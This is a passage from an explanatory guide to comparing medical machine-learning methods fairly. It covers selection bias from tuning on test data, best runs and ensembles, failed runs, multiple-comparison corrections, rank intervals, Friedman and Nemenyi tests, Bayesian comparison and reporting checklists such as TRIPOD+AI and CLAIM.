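Suppose a team tries *k* equally good settings and reports the one with the best test score. If the scores vary independently around the same true value, with a normal distribution and an SD of σ, the best one lies above the average by

$$\sigma\,k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

on average, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative version.

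To apply this to 100 test patients, the team needs the part of the noise that differs between settings. Patients who are hard for every model lower all the scores together and don't affect which model scores highest. For two trained models that disagreed on 12 of the 100 patients, the difference in scores had a standard error of 3.46 points. Each model therefore contributes 3.46/√2 = 2.45 points of independent noise.

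| Equally good candidates | Best one above the average, in SDs | With noise of 2.45 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.1 points |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.5 points |

A team that picks the best of fifty settings on its test set would report an apparent gain of 5.5 points over the average setting, more than twice the lead in the invented example. This gain would disappear on new patients. Correcting the p-value for the number of tests would not make the comparison fair to baselines whose settings were not chosen this way.

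The gain is smaller in practice if many settings make the same errors. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the gain by training 36,000 models on images, signals and short texts. In each search, they tried 30 settings and compared the one that did best on the test data with the one that did best on the validation data. Choosing on the test data gave a significant advantage on all five benchmarks, though it was often small compared with other sources of noise. When they tuned every model on the test data, the rankings hardly changed.

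Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparisons between methods all tuned on the test set can still be informative, but that comparing one of these methods with one tuned on validation data is unfair. They drew their data from pools of 2,767 to 60,000 examples, so their results may be too reassuring for a test set of 100 patients. A clinical team usually also wants to know how accurate the program will be, and a score inflated by selection overstates that accuracy even if the methods are ranked correctly.

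### Best runs and ensembles

Comparing one's best run with the baselines' means is another way of selecting on test data. In the invented example, it would change the comparison from 87.0 against 85.0 to 88 against 85. If two methods are equally good and have a run SD of 1.0, the best of three runs of one method will beat the other's mean by 0.85 points on average. With the run SD of 2.5 that Jordan's formula predicted for this test set, the expected lead is 2.1 points, as large as the lead the team observed.

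Comparing the best runs of two methods is fair only if both methods had the same number of runs. On average, the best of ten runs lies 1.54 SDs above the method's mean, which gives it an advantage of 0.69 SDs over the best of three. Comparing means avoids this bias, but giving every method the same number of runs is still the simplest policy.

An ensemble has an advantage over a single model even when both use the same training method. If 80% of runs classify a patient correctly, a majority vote of three independent runs is right about that patient with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.90. If only 20% of runs do, the vote lowers the probability to 0.10. With a reasonably good method, there are usually more patients of the first kind, so voting raises accuracy.

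The pneumonia benchmark measured the effect of ensembling by averaging the predictions of three seeds. Average precision, another measure of how well a model ranks patients, rose from 0.931 to 0.945 for ResNet-18 and fell by 0.001 for VGG-16. If a team compares an ensemble of its new method with single baselines, it would attribute gains like ResNet-18's to the method, although ensembling could have improved the baselines too. The team should compare either single models or ensembles of the same size for all methods. Isensee and colleagues criticise papers that base their claims on public rankings where only the new method used a compute-intensive ensemble. *A Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Models for Multi-task 3D Brain Tumor* (2026) has the opposite problem because it compares its single models with ensembles that won competitions, and it rightly calls the result "indicative rather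 than conclusive".

### Rules for failed runs

Training sometimes fails because the weights diverge, the computer runs out of memory or the run takes too long, and how the team handles the failure can decide the comparison. When Isensee and colleagues adapted a pretrained network to six datasets, training did not converge on the brain tumour data with the default learning rate, so they recorded a Dice score of 0 for it. Pretraining raised the average score by 1.0 point across the other five datasets, but lowered it by 14.4 points across all six with the zero included.

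In *Rethinking the Handling of Method Failure in Comparison Studies*, Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that it is usually inappropriate to discard failures or fill in a substitute score. Failures tend to happen on particular kinds of data, so leaving them out changes what the study measures. Dropping them for only one method may remove the hardest cases from that method's evaluation. Wünsch and colleagues recommend a fallback that copies what a real user would do. For example, a hospital whose training run diverged would notice the poor validation score and try again, perhaps with a lower learning rate. Wald and colleagues did this with unstable runs and marked them in their table.

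The invented team could write such a rule before it starts. If a run's validation accuracy is still at chance level after a fixed number of epochs, the team restarts it once with a tenth of the learning rate. If the run fails again, it stays in the results with the score of whatever simple method the hospital would use instead. The rule has to apply to all eight methods, and the paper should state how many restarts each one needed. It should also explain any missing runs. The pneumonia benchmark gives calibration results for 26 runs, although nine networks with three seeds each make 27, and doesn't explain the difference.

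Fixing these rules in advance also limits the temptation to try several. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival. It combined nine selections of datasets, two performance measures, four ways of handling failures and four ways of averaging, giving 288 analyses. Twelve of the 13 methods came first or second in at least one analysis. The choice of datasets and performance measure mattered most, and the handling of failures had a smaller effect.

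### Simple baselines

The baselines should include a method that a hospital could use with little effort, such as logistic regression on age, sex and a few standard measurements. In the survival comparison, a model that used the clinical variables but none of the molecular data ranked first or second in about half of the 288 analyses. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a study in which convolutional networks did no better than support vector machines, an older and simpler method, at diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans.

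Simple methods need tuning too. In *TabBioMed*, ridge regression and the elastic net, two linear methods that shrink their coefficients to avoid overfitting, had average ranks of about 11 among 21 models, while the untuned plain linear model had an average rank of 15. The best model's average rank was 8.0, and the ten leading models did not differ significantly. A team that included only the plain linear model would greatly underestimate linear methods.

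For images, a classifier based on file properties or on the hospital's name is also a useful baseline. It should perform poorly, and if it does well, the dataset contains a shortcut that makes high scores from the other methods hard to interpret.

### Scores copied from earlier papers

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper avoids training the baseline again. This is acceptable if both papers use the same test patients, image processing and metric, and allow the same training and pretraining data. The baseline's settings must also have been chosen without the test data.

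Few pairs of papers meet all these conditions. For the children's X-rays, two earlier studies report accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%, but both pooled the official training and test images and split them again. ViT-B/16 reached 85.8% on the untouched test set. These three accuracies can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different patients and, given what the file properties reveal in the training images, partly from different tasks.

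Shared protocols make it easier to reuse published baseline results. Kutlusan and Li used a standard division of five colonoscopy collections, so they could compare their results with published ones. They could not do this for skin images, because they had removed test images that also appeared in the training set. *Nanopath*'s developers reused published results for large pathology models where they existed and otherwise ran the same benchmarks themselves.

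Even under a shared protocol, a copied score is more useful for checking that a team's own baseline is competent than for showing that its new method is better. Kutlusan and Li used published scores for such a check. In a comparison with a new method, the old score may reflect an outdated training recipe. A copied mean also comes without individual predictions, so the team can't do a paired comparison. In the invented example, it would have to use the unpaired standard error of 4.9 points instead of the paired 3.5.

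### The cost of tuning every baseline

Tuning eight methods with 50 settings each takes 400 training runs, and running each tuned method three times adds 24. At an hour per run, the total is nearly 18 days on one processor. Nested cross-validation with five outer and five inner folds would multiply the 400 tuning runs by 25. In *TabBioMed*, tuning and refitting took 95% of the 5,334 hours of computation. Full tuning quickly becomes impractical with large 3D networks. The slowest network that Isensee and colleagues tested needed 233 hours for one training run, so trying 50 settings would take about 16 months.

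A team can save time by stopping weak settings early. For example, it could train 64 settings for an eighth of the full time, then continue the best 32 to a quarter, the best 16 to the midpoint, and the best 8 to the end. This takes as much computation as 20 full trainings instead of 64. *Missing-Modality-Aware Graph Neural Network for Cancer Classification* (2025) used a similar scheme with 100 trials for every method, including its own. Stopping settings early can eliminate some that learn slowly but finish well, like the small version of LoRA that needed 40 epochs.

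Baselines that configure themselves, as nnU-Net does, also reduce the work. Teams can also freeze a pretrained network, provided they do the same for every method. This saves work because they can calculate the network's output for each image once and reuse it for all settings.

If the budget still isn't enough, the team should try fewer settings for every method, keeping the number equal. Trying ten settings per method allows a fair comparison of how the methods perform with little tuning, although some might do better with more. The team can also compare fewer methods, since three well-tuned baselines provide better evidence than seven with default settings. A team that has already tuned only its own method can add a row to the results table for that method with default settings, to show how much of its lead came from tuning.

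## Testing and ranking many methods at once

So far the invented team has compared its new method with only one of the seven baselines. Comparing all eight methods with each other takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 tests, one for each pair. If the team only claims that its new method is better than the baselines, it needs seven tests, one for each baseline. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, advises against testing all pairs to support that narrower claim, because each unnecessary test makes the others less likely to detect a real difference.

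Each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. If eight methods are equally good, seven independent tests at the 5% level have about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of giving at least one false positive.

The team's seven tests are not independent, because the same run of the new method, on the same 100 patients, is part of every comparison. If the new method happens to suit these patients, it will look good against all the baselines. Suppose the methods' scores have equal and independent noise, apart from the difficulty of the patients, which cancels out when the team subtracts one score from another. Any two of the seven differences then have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance of a false positive is lower:

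| Tests | If the tests were independent | With shared patients and methods |
|---|---|---|
| New method against each of 7 baselines | 30% | 23% |
| All 28 pairs | 76% | 51% |

The average number of false positives stays at 0.35 for seven tests, so the false positives come in clusters. Significant gains over four baselines in one paper are therefore not four separate pieces of evidence.

### Holm's correction and the false discovery rate

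The chance of at least one false positive in a group of tests is the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee but finds at least as many differences:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on, up to 0.05/1 for the largest.
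3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. The results before it are significant, and the rest are not.

Suppose the team compares one run of the new method with one run of each baseline. Baseline G is the best baseline, with the mid-p value of 0.58 from the earlier comparison, and the other p-values are new:

| Baseline | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant (Holm) | False discovery threshold | Significant (false discovery rate) |
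|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0071 | yes | 0.0071 | yes |
| B | 0.004 | 0.0083 | yes | 0.0143 | yes |
| C | 0.008 | 0.0100 | yes | 0.0214 | yes |
| D | 0.015 | 0.0125 | no | 0.0286 | yes |
| E | 0.030 | 0.0167 | no | 0.0357 | yes |
| F | 0.045 | 0.0250 | no | 0.0429 | no |
| G | 0.58 | 0.0500 | no | 0.0500 | no |

Six of the seven p-values are below 0.05. Three differences remain significant with Holm's correction and two with Bonferroni's. Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive however the tests are correlated, but it doesn't fix p-values that were too small to begin with, such as those from an ordinary *t* test on cross-validation folds.

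A team can claim that its method beats *every* baseline without a correction for multiple tests if all seven p-values are below 0.05. The claim is false if even one baseline is equally good, and the test against that baseline has only a 5% chance of a false positive. Here the p-value for baseline G is not below 0.05, so the results don't support the claim. A correction is needed for claims that pick out the significant results, such as "better than A, B and C".

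Medical statisticians disagree about whether to correct for multiple tests in a similar case, trials that compare several treatments with one control group. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that correction shouldn't be required if the treatments are distinct. This argument is weaker for a paper about one new method, because all seven tests are used to support that method.

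The last two columns use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The threshold for the *i*-th smallest p-value is 0.05 × *i*/7. The team finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, here 0.030, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. The procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation, but not for every kind of correlation.

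Controlling the false discovery rate is enough when the results are a list of candidates for further study and one wrong entry does little harm. For a paper's main claim, Holm's correction is safer. Demšar considers the false discovery rate less suitable for comparing algorithms because researchers have to decide what rate is acceptable. This objection is weak because researchers also have to choose the family-wise rate, such as 5%. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* argues for controlling the false discovery rate in trials, and *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) controls it within named groups of comparisons.

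Either correction covers only the tests that the researchers put in the same group. *SegWithU* (2026), a study of uncertainty in image segmentation, applies Holm's correction to all pairs of methods, but separately for each of the 12 combinations of three datasets and four metrics. If these 12 groups were independent and no methods differed, the chance of at least one false positive would be up to 46%. Correcting each group separately is acceptable if the researchers treat each one as a separate question, but not if they highlight whichever metric gives a significant result.

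### Testing only against the best-looking baseline

Testing the new method only against the highest-scoring baseline does not remove the need for the correction, because the team can select that baseline only by looking at all seven test scores.

Comparing the new method with the best of seven baselines usually puts the new method at a disadvantage, because the highest of seven scores is likely to be a lucky one. With the noise of 2.45 points per model calculated earlier, the best of seven equally good baselines would score 3.3 points above their average. The two-point lead may therefore understate the new method's advantage over baseline G.

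It can also hide a stronger rival. Suppose the new method gets 870 of 1,000 patients right, and two baselines get 850 and 848:

| Baseline | Patients right | Only the new method right | Only the baseline right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking | 850 | 30 | 10 | 0.002 |
| Second | 848 | 121 | 99 | 0.14 |

The new method clearly beats the best-looking baseline, but the second baseline's predictions differ from the new method's on many more patients, and that baseline could still be better. A team that tests the new method against only the first baseline would wrongly conclude that it has beaten them all.

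A paper comparing its method with seven rivals can test it against all seven, or choose the main rival before seeing the test scores, for example by validation results. Choosing a weak baseline after seeing the scores is much worse because, even if all eight methods are equally good, the gap between the highest and lowest scores has a 51% chance of appearing statistically significant without correction for multiple comparisons.

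### How uncertain a rank is

Sorting the table by mean score ranks the methods from first to eighth. To show how uncertain that ranking is, the team can extend the earlier bootstrap over patients and runs to all eight methods, drawing the same patients for each. In every resample, the team recalculates the mean scores and ranks the methods again. A method's rank interval is the range covering the middle 95% of its ranks across resamples.

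The new method led baseline G, the second-best method, by 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 3.55. It would therefore rank above baseline G in only about 71% of the resamples.

*Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) provides software called challengeR that repeatedly resamples the patients and ranks the methods again each time. This bootstrap treats the observed gaps between methods as the true ones. Even among equally good methods, one will come first by luck, and it will tend to rank high in the resamples too.

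A second approach avoids this by counting significant differences. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) describes how to turn corrected tests into rank intervals:

- best possible rank = 1 + the number of methods that are significantly better
- worst possible rank = the number of methods − the number that are significantly worse

No baseline is significantly better than the new method, and three are significantly worse after Holm's correction. The new method's rank is therefore between first and fifth. The paper should name baselines D, E, F and G as the ones that the team cannot distinguish from the new method.

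Seven tests are enough for one method's interval if the team chose that method in advance. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes this from intervals for all methods at once, which have to account for every pair. The team also needs all 28 pairs if it wants an interval for whichever method scored highest.

The methods in the leading group may not be equally good. In one of Demšar's examples, one version of a program was significantly worse than two others, and a fourth version did not differ significantly from any of the three. Demšar concludes that the data are insufficient to place the fourth version, rather than that it belongs to both groups.

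### Rankings in medical imaging competitions

Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, examined 150 competitions with 549 tasks. The median test set had 20 cases. For 56 segmentation tasks from 2015, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test cases and re-ranked the teams on each. The winner remained stable in only 21% of the tasks with the Dice score, and in 11% and 9% with two versions of the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two outlines are. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could each have come first if the right test case had been removed.

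Resampling the patients doesn't cover every source of instability. Maier-Hein and colleagues also changed other parts of the evaluation:

- **Metric.** The original Hausdorff distance uses the largest gap between two outlines, while a common variant uses the 95th percentile. In one task, switching to the variant moved the last of ten teams to first place.
- **Reference outlines.** In 13 comparisons between specialists who had outlined the same images, the Dice rankings differed in 15% and the Hausdorff rankings in 46%.
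- **Missing results.** Some competitions ignored cases for which a team submitted nothing. Under that rule, a quarter of the 419 losing programs could have won by leaving out their worst cases.

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) tested how labels affect rankings by resampling the specialists' annotations of each image. Rankings were more stable in eight of nine tasks when average precision was adjusted for disagreement between specialists. Adjusting AUROC in the same way made them significantly more stable in only three tasks.

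Some rankings are stable. In *LNQ 2023 challenge* (2024), a competition in outlining lymph nodes, the same team came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. Wiesenfarth and colleagues found both stable and unstable rankings in a single competition with 19 programs. The winner of a task with many test cases came first in every bootstrap sample, but in a task with ten test cases, one program's rank interval ran from fourth to thirteenth.

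Often only part of a ranking is reliable. In a competition on eye scans, described in *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025), the intervals of the top two teams did not overlap, but those of the third- to ninth-placed teams overlapped substantially. In a second task, predicting how the disease would progress, no two teams differed significantly. The best score in that task came almost entirely from recognising patients with stable disease, the largest class.

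Rankings can be unreliable even in competitions with larger prizes and more entrants. Varoquaux and Cheplygina studied eight medical competitions on Kaggle, a platform that scores entries on one test set during the competition and on a hidden one at the end. In five of the eight, the typical change in an entry's score between the two test sets was larger than the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10%. These comparisons kept the trained models fixed, and retraining adds more uncertainty, as in the simulation where the winner of a prostate cancer challenge came first again only 38% of the time.

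### Why average scores mislead across datasets

Papers that compare methods on several datasets often rank them by average score. Suppose a new method scores one point lower than an existing one on four datasets and ten points higher on a fifth. Its average lead is 1.2 points, although it is worse on most datasets.

A percentage point of accuracy also doesn't mean the same thing on every dataset. Raising accuracy from 96% to 98% removes half of the errors, while raising it from 58% to 60% removes about one in twenty. Demšar accepts averaging across datasets when they are closely related, such as records of one disease from several hospitals. An average across a mixture of brain recordings, skin images and blood tests has no clear meaning.

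### The Wilcoxon test on dataset differences

To compare two methods across datasets, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It uses one difference per dataset, so the sample size is the number of datasets. Suppose two methods differ by these amounts of AUROC:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 | Dataset 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, in points | +2.1 | +0.4 | +1.3 | −0.2 | +0.9 | +3.0 |
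| Rank by size, ignoring the sign | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The ranks of the losses add up to 1. Only two of the 64 combinations of signs give a sum of 1 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 2/64 = 0.0625. As with paired runs, p can fall below 0.05 only with six or more datasets, and with exactly six the new method has to win on all of them.

Demšar's table for the simpler sign test, which only counts wins, is too lenient. It lists five wins out of five as significant at the 5% level, and also 11 wins out of 14, for which the exact p-value is 0.057. In Demšar's example with 11 wins on 14 datasets, the Wilcoxon test gives about 0.01 because the losses were mostly small.

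The dependence between cross-validation folds is not a problem here because the team uses cross-validation only to get a score for each dataset and estimates the uncertainty from the differences between datasets. But the datasets must be independent, so two public collections that share images, like the colonoscopy test sets mentioned earlier, should not count as separate datasets.

### The Friedman test and the Nemenyi critical difference

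For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. Within each dataset, the best method gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. The test then checks whether the average ranks differ more than they would by chance. With *k* methods, *N* datasets and average ranks *R<sub>j</sub>*, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

A large value shows that some methods differ, but not which ones. The usual next step is the Nemenyi test, which calls two methods different if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

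$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

For eight methods at the 5% level, *q* is 3.031 for all pairs. If the team compares only its new method with the others, the Bonferroni–Dunn test uses 2.690 instead. With ten datasets, the square root is √(72/60) = 1.095, so two average ranks must differ by 3.3:

| Datasets | Critical difference, all 28 pairs | Critical difference, new method against 7 baselines |
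|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Average ranks lie between 1 and 8, so a difference of 3.3 is nearly half of the possible range. Separating two methods whose average ranks differ by 1 takes 111 datasets, more than any clinical team is likely to have.

The choice of comparisons can change which differences are significant. Demšar gives an example with four versions of a decision tree program, one with default settings and three tuned in different ways, on 14 datasets. The Friedman test was significant, but the Nemenyi test, which compares every pair, found no pair significantly different because the largest difference in average rank was 1.18, below the critical difference of 1.25. When Demšar compared only the three tuned versions with the default and used Holm's correction, two were significantly better than the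 default.

### When other methods change the result

Whether the Nemenyi test finds a difference between two methods depends on which other methods are in the table, which is a more serious problem than the test's low power. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, describe how the result can change when a team includes weaker versions of its own method.

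Suppose a new method and a rival each win on 10 of 20 datasets, and the table also lists six weakened versions of the new method. Where the rival wins, it ranks first and the new method second. Where the new method wins, its six variants also beat the rival, which drops to eighth:

| | 10 datasets where the rival wins | 10 datasets where the new method wins | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
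| Rival | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |

The difference of 3.0 exceeds the critical difference of 2.3, so the new method is significantly better by the Nemenyi test, even though each method won half the time. Papers often include such variants to show what each component contributes, so this can happen without intent to mislead.

The same effect can hide a real difference. In a simulation by Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, one method was clearly better than another on 20 datasets. A sign test detected the difference 94% of the time, but when they added three much better methods to the table, the Nemenyi-type test detected it only 5% of the time. They also compared real programs on 54 datasets. Whether two of them differed significantly depended on which two others were in the table, and they did for seven of the ten possible choices.

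The recommended procedure is a Wilcoxon test for each pair of methods, with a correction such as Holm's. This is the better choice, but it needs enough datasets. With ten datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024 = 0.00195. Holm's first threshold for 28 pairs is lower, at 0.05/28 = 0.00179, so no pair can be significant. The minimum is 11 datasets for 28 comparisons and 9 for seven comparisons. A team with fewer should show the difference on each dataset and not claim a general ranking.

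### The Bayesian alternative

A p-value doesn't give the probability that one method is better than another. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, argue that researchers should calculate this probability directly with Bayesian methods. These start from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible difference is before the experiment, and update it with the data.

The calculation also uses a zone of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. Benavoli and colleagues set its limits at one percentage point of accuracy either side of zero, but a clinical team can use the smallest difference it considers relevant. The calculation gives the probabilities that the new method is better by more than the limit, that the two methods are practically equal, and that the new method is worse by more than the limit.

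For cross-validation on one dataset, they combine a prior that favours no particular difference with the corrected variance from the corrected resampled *t* test. The probabilities then follow a *t* distribution around the observed difference. The invented team's ten rounds of five folds gave a difference of 2.0 points, a standard error of 1.8 and 49 degrees of freedom:

| Zone of practical equivalence | New method better | Practically equal | New method worse |
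|---|---|---|---|
| ± 1 point | 71% | 24% | 5% |
| ± 2 points | 50% | 48% | 2% |

These numbers are more informative than p = 0.28. With the two-point zone, the new method is very unlikely to be worse by a relevant amount and has about a 50% chance of being better by a relevant amount.

Benavoli and colleagues compared five classification programs on 54 datasets, which gave 540 pairwise comparisons, and required a probability above 95% for a Bayesian decision:

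| Corrected *t* test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equal | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

In one of the six contradictory cases, a hepatitis dataset, p was 0.048 but the mean difference was only 0.2 points. The contrast was sharper across all the datasets combined. One version of a decision tree program was slightly but consistently better than another. The Wilcoxon test gave p below 0.001 for these two versions, while a Bayesian version of the same test gave a probability of practically 100% that they were equivalent.

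The Bayesian approach does not strengthen the evidence. With this prior, the probability that the new method is better at all is 86%, which is 1 − 0.28/2, and it depends on the same assumed correlation between folds. The prior also makes a gain of 20 points as plausible as a gain of one, which gives too much weight to large gains in a field where most real improvements are small. If a team calculates 28 such probabilities and reports the highest, it has still selected a lucky result.

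Choosing the limits of the zone also takes judgement, and *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) acknowledges that no set of limits is uniquely correct.

### A staged comparison for limited computing

More comparisons require more patients, but less steeply than one might expect. If two trained models disagree on 12% of patients, these are the numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a particular two-point difference, with a Bonferroni correction:

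| Comparisons | Test patients |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,350 |
| 2 | 2,850 |
| 7 | 3,750 |
| 28 | 4,700 |

Each additional method adds several runs to the computing time. Bosma and colleagues needed 180 hours for one ensemble. If every run took that long, ten runs of eight methods would take 600 days on one processor, and ten runs of three methods would take 225 days.

A team with limited computing can therefore divide the work into two stages:

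1. **Screen all the methods.** Tune all eight with the same small budget and compare them by cross-validation on the patients already available. No significance tests are necessary at this stage.
2. **Choose the finalists.** Keep the new method and the two strongest baselines. If the new method is clearly behind, stop.
3. **Fix the plan.** Write down the finalists, their settings, the number of runs, the smallest relevant difference and the statistical test.
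4. **Compare the finalists on fresh patients.** Train each finalist about ten times, test all of them on patients who played no part in the first stage, and correct for two comparisons.

The finalists need to be tested on new patients because they were selected partly by luck in the screening. The team then doesn't have to correct for the methods it dropped. Kaggle's hidden test sets work the same way. In a competition on collapsed lungs, Varoquaux and Cheplygina found that the drop in programs' performance from the public set to the hidden set was larger than the winner's lead. They also point out that when many research groups reuse one public dataset, some method will eventually do well on it by chance, even if each group tests only once.

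The first-stage screening can eliminate the best method, and the second stage can't correct that. If the standard error of a difference in the first stage is 1.8 points, a method that is truly two points better than a rival will score lower about 13% of the time. It is sensible to keep the third-best baseline too if its score is close to the second's. The paper should report the screening results for all eight methods, but claim superiority only over the baselines tested in the second stage.

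New patients are usually harder to find than computing time. They can come from another hospital or from the months after the first dataset was collected. With 500 new patients and two comparisons, the team would have only about a 17% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two trained models, but about an 85% chance of detecting a five-point difference. If the team can't find that many patients, it can report its results as a screening, with rank intervals and no declared winner.

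## Reporting the results and judging a published table

Readers of the invented team's paper can check only what the team prints or releases. Guidelines for medical AI research specify much of what a team should publish, but they are vague about comparisons between methods.

### What the guidelines require

Three guidelines apply most directly. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test a clinical prediction model, and *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (Collins, Moons, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) explains its items. CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging, and *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues, 2024) updates it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents STARD-AI, which covers studies of diagnostic accuracy.

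| Guideline | Uncertainty of a score | Repeated training | Comparisons between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Confidence interval for every performance estimate | Any checks of stability, such as redeveloping the model on bootstrap samples | Methods used, and criteria for calling a model superior |
| CLAIM | SD, confidence interval or both | Sensitivity to "initial conditions" | Appropriate significance tests |
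| STARD-AI | Precision, such as a 95% confidence interval | Any analyses of variability, marked as planned or exploratory | Methods used |

CLAIM's rule on uncertainty is the weakest. The invented team's 87.0 ± 1.0 would satisfy it, although a run SD does not measure how much the result depends on which patients were chosen. CLAIM is stricter about tuning. Authors should list every setting, the range they searched, the search strategy and how they chose the final model.

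TRIPOD+AI has the most useful rule on comparisons, because it requires authors to explain what would count as superior performance. But it doesn't require an interval for the difference between two models. STARD-AI's item on comparisons repeats the wording of the 2015 guideline for diagnostic tests in general.

All three guidelines require authors to explain the size of the test set. None sets a number of training runs, mentions a correction for multiple comparisons, or requires authors to define their error bars. The conference checklist reproduced in *CLR-voyance* does require authors to define error bars. André and colleagues present their work on confidence intervals as groundwork for future consensus guidelines on reporting uncertainty.

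*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging studies rather than writing them. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. It distinguishes bias, a systematic error, from imprecision, which comes from a small test sample. A study can therefore be unbiased and still too small to rank two methods. The tool's questions on analysis cover sample size, validation strategy, missing data, data leakage and overfitting, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used it.

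The US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies, but these describe the performance of one device and can't replace a confidence interval for the difference between two devices.

### Whether checklists change practice

The evidence that checklists improve reporting is weak. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combined earlier reviews that had scored 421 imaging studies against CLAIM's 2020 version. The median study reported 68% of the applicable items. Compliance was higher in studies published after CLAIM appeared than in earlier ones, but there was no upward trend after 2020. There was no comparison group, so something other than CLAIM may have caused the difference.

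The items that matter most for comparing methods were among the worst reported. At least half of the studies left out the precision of their accuracy estimates, the measures of significance and uncertainty, or how they had set the sample size. Reporting of sample size improved over time.

Few authors seem to complete the checklist. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises an analysis of 118 papers that cited CLAIM. Only 10% supplied a completed checklist, while more than half mentioned some adherence without supplying one. Checklists that are filled in can still have gaps, as when one team that studied acoustic measurements used *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* but left the entries for sample size and for data and code availability blank.

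Checklists also don't guarantee that a reported test is valid, because an author can truthfully tick "statistical test reported" for an invalid test. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* found that strict journal policies, which included reporting checklists, made no difference to the share of invalid tests.

### The minimum report

For a comparison like the invented one, the paper or its supplement should give at least:

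1. what the team changed between runs (seeds, data splits, tuning) and what it kept fixed
2. the number of runs per method, including failed and restarted ones, and the number of test patients with and without the disease
3. the score of every run
4. the run SD and the confidence interval from the patients, in separate columns
5. the paired difference between the new method and each baseline, with its interval, and the smallest relevant difference
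6. the statistical test and its unit of analysis, such as the patient, image, fold or run
7. the number of comparisons and the correction for them
8. the number of settings tried for each method, the data used to choose among them, and the source of any copied score
9. a file with every prediction

Zeng and colleagues give further recommendations for cross-validation, and *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* for thresholds and data splits.

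The file of predictions is the most valuable item, because readers can use it to calculate most of the other items. For eight methods, three runs and 100 patients, it has 2,400 rows. Each row needs a random patient number, the method, the run, the correct diagnosis and the model's output. If privacy rules prevent the team from releasing the file, the team can print how many patients both models got right, how many each model alone got right, and how many neither did. In the comparison with the best baseline, those counts were 80, 7, 5 and 8.

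A promise to share the data later is a poor substitute for sharing it with the paper. Collins and colleagues tell authors not to write "Data available upon reasonable request" unless they explain what counts as reasonable.

### The example rewritten

Suppose the invented team tuned every method with 50 settings on its validation data. The rows for the new method and the best baseline, G, would then look like this:

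| Method | Patients right in runs 1, 2, 3 | Mean | Run SD | 95% interval from patients | New method's lead, with 95% interval | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 86, 88, 87 | 87.0 | 1.0 | 79.0 to 92.2 | – | 50 |
| Baseline G | 84, 85, 86 | 85.0 | 1.0 | 76.7 to 90.7 | 2.0 (−5.0 to 9.0) | 50 |

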